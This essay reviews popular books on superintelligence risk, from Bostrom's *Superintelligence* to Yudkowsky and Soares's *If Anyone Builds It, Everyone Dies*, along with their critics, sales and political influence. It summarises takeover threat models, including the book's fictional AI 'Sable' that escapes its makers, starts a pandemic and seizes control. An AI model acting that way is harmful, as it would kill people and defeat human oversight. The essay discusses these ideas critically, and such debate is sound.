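The book reached number 17 on the New York Times list of bestselling science books in August 2014, which was unusual for a dense work from a university press. A commenter on the forecasting site Manifold later estimated, without giving a source, that it and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year.

Several technologists publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that it was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it in 2015. In February that year, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, ten months before he and Musk helped to found OpenAI.

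In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, including $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom at Oxford.

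The book helped to make superintelligence a respectable subject among people who were already becoming interested in it. The research agenda published with the letter cites the book, and Musk had clearly read it before he gave the money. But the letter itself doesn't mention superintelligence, the institute was already running when the book came out, and Hawking, Tegmark and Stuart Russell had warned about superintelligent machines in a newspaper article two months earlier. Nobody can say how much of the money Musk would have given without the book.

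Bostrom's book also had effects he might not have wanted. The founders of OpenAI took superintelligence seriously and set out to build it. Something similar had happened with Yudkowsky's writing, according to Transformer's *Book Review*, a review of his 2025 book. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first big investor, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

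### The critics of *Superintelligence*

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Davis thought the case for a fast takeoff depended on this assumption, even if Bostrom could call it a simplification.

Davis also questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that the fairly small change in the brain that separates us from other apes made an enormous difference. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would happen if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse.

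The gorilla comparison can't answer Davis's question, because it is the one case in which a better brain led to control of the planet. The best reply is that elephants don't do science. A machine that was better than people at inventing things would have the ability that made the human case unusual, so the elephant is a poor model for it. Davis's point still holds against the idea that any increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in power.

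In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of a leading AI society when machines would reach superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take longer, and 25 per cent said never. Three-quarters of them therefore thought superintelligence would arrive eventually, which is most of what Bostrom had claimed about its possibility, although Etzioni presented the survey as a refutation of Bostrom.

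### Tegmark and Russell

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) begins with a story in which a secret team builds an AI called Prometheus that earns its own money online and ends up running the world. Following Moravec, Tegmark pictures human skills as a landscape of different heights, with rising water representing what computers can do. The water had covered arithmetic and chess long before he wrote, but other skills were still well above it. This picture is better than a single line from mouse to Einstein because it allows for machines that are superhuman at one thing and poor at another, which is how AI has developed. However, it doesn't show how fast computers are gaining new skills.

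In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, used Bostrom's comparison to name the "gorilla problem", the question of whether people can keep control of their own future in a world with more intelligent machines. He dismissed forecasts based on computing power alone, because a badly designed program on a faster machine only gives the wrong answer sooner. He thought that human-level AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs and that nobody could predict when they would come. To warn against overconfidence, he described how Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day of reading the remark. Experts can be badly wrong when they say something will never happen, as this example shows, though many have been right.

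### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the most uncompromising of these books. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from trying.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises their reasons for expecting superintelligence at all: companies are trying to build it and would profit from it, AI could take over the work of AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. Like Bostrom, the authors also list fast hardware and easy copying as advantages of machines. They don't predict a date.

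They define superintelligence in two ways. In one place it is a mind that beats every human at almost every mental task, and in another it is "smarter than humanity collectively". Chollet's objection about civilisation concerns the difference between them, because a machine could meet the first definition and still be unable to do what eight billion people can do together.

The book uses our position among animals to show what a superintelligence could do. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that a tiger can eat a person, but people could kill every tiger on Earth and have to make an effort not to do it by accident. The book also compares a war against a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

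The cavalry comparison shows the effect of better technology, not of greater intelligence. Soldiers in 1825 had the same brains as soldiers today, and the modern army would win because of two centuries of accumulated science and industry. The comparison supports the argument about AI only if a more intelligent machine would develop better technology quickly, despite the bottlenecks in research.

Chalmers uses evolution to argue that engineers can produce intelligence, but in this book Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that training a mind for one purpose can leave it wanting something else. Their example is that natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet people went on to invent ice cream and calorie-free sweeteners. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Whether or not that objection holds, the analogy concerns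 what machines will want, and it adds nothing to the case that they can become much more capable than we are.

### Old arguments and new machines

Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's wiki article quotes Adam Becker in The Atlantic, who found it "tendentious and rambling" and said it made no scientific case, and Paul Wood in The Spectator, who called it important. The San Francisco Chronicle's reviewer recommended it. The bookseller The Nile reprints praise from Tegmark, who called it the most important book of the decade. The most useful criticism came from people who already worried about AI.

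In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the first two-thirds of the book repeat what Yudkowsky was writing between 2005 and 2008, when he imagined that programmers would write an AI by hand. Modern systems learn from data instead, and the authors emphasize that engineers "grow" them without understanding the result. Yet the authors reach the same conclusions as before, and Collier suspects that no fact about real AI systems could have changed those conclusions.

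She anticipates the obvious reply that the argument never depended on how engineers would build the machine. That is fair for headroom, since skulls and neurons have the same limits whichever method engineers use. It is much less fair for speed, where the best evidence is the record of actual systems. Language models have improved fairly predictably as companies made them larger, and they spent years between the village idiot and Einstein, which Yudkowsky had not expected.

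Collier's more serious complaint is that the book barely mentions fast takeoff, although she thinks the rest of the book depends on it. She counts two sentences on it, in the introduction. The authors say that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. That would be true if AI jumped from harmless to overwhelming, but if it improved gradually, people could learn from each step.

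Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's essay by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, and she has the stronger argument on this point. One can argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous once it existed without assuming anything about speed, but the claim that nothing we learn beforehand will help requires a sharp break between the AIs we can study safely and the first one that could defeat us. Kraus couldn't find a clear reason in the book to expect such a break, and he guesses that the authors are thinking of how quickly humans surpassed chimpanzees. If so, the book's case for despair depends on an analogy with apes that the authors never properly defend.

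The Argument's reviewer, who agreed with about half of what the authors say, also thought the weakest part was the idea that a company might accidentally create superintelligence overnight. She expected the leading companies to produce systems that were superhuman in some respects but still far from general superintelligence.

The book's scenario shows how hard it is to imagine the steps in between. In three chapters of fiction, an AI called Sable escapes from its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis from the start, yet its makers do almost no safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. Kraus called this implausible in December 2025. Less than a year later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and by then METR had examined the company that made the model. People had clearly taken some precautions as AI improved,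 though that doesn't show the world is safe.

### Why there are still monkeys

Transformer's reviewer liked the analogies with evolution but thought the authors did not convincingly explain why humans have let monkeys survive. If a more intelligent species wipes out others whenever that suits its aims, monkeys should have died out long ago.

A reader replied in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares address the same objection in the book's online supplement, using horses as the example. The commenter added that more than half of primate species are endangered. People have seldom set out to kill monkeys, but they wanted timber and farmland from the places where monkeys lived. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AI, which could use up something we need without hating us.

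The reply is strong on the facts about primates, though it includes the concession that a dominant species can leave others alive, sometimes out of affection or because removing them isn't worth the effort. Neither side disputes that humans control the monkeys' future. The objection is about what a superintelligence would choose to do, so it doesn't challenge the claim about ability.

Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, attacks the claim about ability. The book's authors define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, since predicting and steering are separate abilities. Google Maps, for example, can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The authors reply in their online supplement that good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment.

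The reviewer is right that one ability doesn't guarantee the other. But the reviewer also says that language models have no goals and no means of acting, and that the parts of AI agents that plan rely on traditional programming. Companies now deliberately train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks.

A better point in the same review is that some systems can't be predicted by any shortcut. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever anyone does to them, and a superintelligence would face much of the same uncertainty as human planners. This rules out a machine that foresees everything, but a machine could still greatly outperform us, just as a chess program can beat any human without working out every possible game.

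### Sales, politicians and a survey

*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reported that the book reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 in hardcover. According to the post, the authors and much of the community had tried very hard to make this happen. MIRI (2026) says the book might never have made the list without supporters' help.

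Sales fell off quickly. In the week that ended on 27 September 2025, the book's second, it was not among the 25 titles in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025). The last of those sold 3,694 copies, and the first, by Kamala Harris, sold 170,124. Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, a forecasting market that uses play money, gave a 78 per cent chance of between 20,000 and 99,999 copies worldwide in the first year. (The page also shows an "expected" figure of about 202,000, but small bets on sales in the millions pull that average up.)

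Far more people heard the argument through interviews. MIRI (2025) says the authors' appearances had millions of views, and that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. By June 2026 the book had editions in seven other languages, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

| Claim about the book's political effect | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Representative Brad Sherman took notice of it | He held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and referred to the book in February when he announced a bill on controlling AI |
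| Senator Bernie Sanders heard the authors' case | They briefed him along with other researchers, and he released a video of the meeting |
| It influenced several members of Congress | MIRI says that members told it so, without naming them |
| It made the public more aware of the danger | MIRI's impression from coverage and conversations |

The first two are public events that anyone can check, but the only source for the others is the authors' own institute. Sanders went on to hold a forum on the dangers of AI in April 2026, and in August he asked three AI companies to pause (Obeidallah 2026, *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity*). In his letter, he cited almost daily stories about companies losing control of their systems. Those stories would have worried a senator who had never heard of the book, so the letter is weak evidence of the book's influence.

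In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to measure persuasion directly by surveying people at a Harvard talk about the book in March 2026. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it if companies carried on unimpeded.

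| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The jump in the median looks larger than it was, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 kept their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with 9 of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

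Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to come. The audience was also already far more worried than most people. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The study shows that an hour with one of the book's authors can change the views of some interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. It doesn't test the effect of reading the book, and participants weren't asked whether they thought superintelligence was possible or close.

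Such effects may also be fragile. AI Impacts tested several arguments on members of the public, including a "second species" argument much like the gorilla comparison. According to a comment on AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, adding counterarguments dramatically reversed the effect.

### The sceptics' books

Sceptics have written popular books too. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson attacked the belief that human-level AI is inevitable. He divided reasoning into deduction, generalising from examples, and guessing at an explanation, as a doctor does with an unusual rash. He argued that computers could do the first two, but that nobody knew how to program the third and more data wouldn't supply it. He was right that forecasters often assumed the missing ideas would turn up. But AI systems have since found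 new proofs, which takes a lot of guessing at what might be true, so he drew the line between what data can and can't teach in the wrong place.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human-level AI is impossible because the brain is a kind of complex system that mathematics can't model well enough to run on a computer. Their premise may well be true of exact simulation. That would damage Chalmers's argument from copying the brain, but not his argument from evolution or learning, because engineers can build a machine that does an animal's job well without modelling the animal, just as they built aeroplanes without simulating birds.

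Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Most of the book is about products that don't work, such as software marketed as predicting which people will commit crimes. On general intelligence, they describe progress as a ladder, from programmable machines to language models, on which each step lets computers take on new tasks with less effort. Nobody knows how many steps remain, or whether current methods lead to the next one. This is a sensible objection to confident dates, but it doesn't rule out rapid progress, since each step could take little time.

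In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mostly a marketing term, and that people who fear superintelligence help to sell AI. They distrust the idea of general intelligence partly because of IQ testing's role in eugenics. That history is a good reason to be careful with IQ scores, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't use IQ, and a machine's abilities don't depend on who invented the word for them. Bender and Hanna also describe language models as machines that extrude text, which is hard to reconcile with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument that companies gain from exaggerating what their products can do is stronger.

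### What popular versions did to the arguments

Yudkowsky and Soares simplified their arguments on purpose. *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, which announced their book, quotes a MIRI newsletter saying that the race to build superintelligence continues because too few people know of the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly if they talk about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that when the reviewer was giving out grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over better-connected groups, and it answered "moral clarity". Someone who wants to make a subject safe to discuss has good reason to be brief and certain, and endorsements of the book from Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and others suggest that this partly worked.

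The argument that machines could far surpass us survived popularisation well, and in some ways improved. Moravec and Kurzweil based it on estimates of the brain's computing power that differed a thousandfold. Comparisons with gorillas and tigers don't depend on such estimates. The Argument's reviewer offers an even better comparison, drawn from her own children. A five-year-old who plans to trap a parent and eat ice cream will fail, because the child doesn't know what would give the plan away. The parent needs only more knowledge and somewhat better planning to see through it, and an AI could have both advantages over us long before the gap in intelligence was as large as the one between us and mice.

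The case for speed is weaker in Yudkowsky and Soares's book than in earlier ones. Kurzweil gave figures that readers could check, and Bostrom set out an equation whose assumptions critics could attack. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out most of that reasoning but keep a conclusion that needs some of it. This gap has made it easier for reviewers to dismiss the whole argument, although Yudkowsky has defended fast takeoff at length elsewhere. Collier, who doesn't accept Yudkowsky's conclusions, advises anyone who wants to understand them to skip the book and read his old blog posts.
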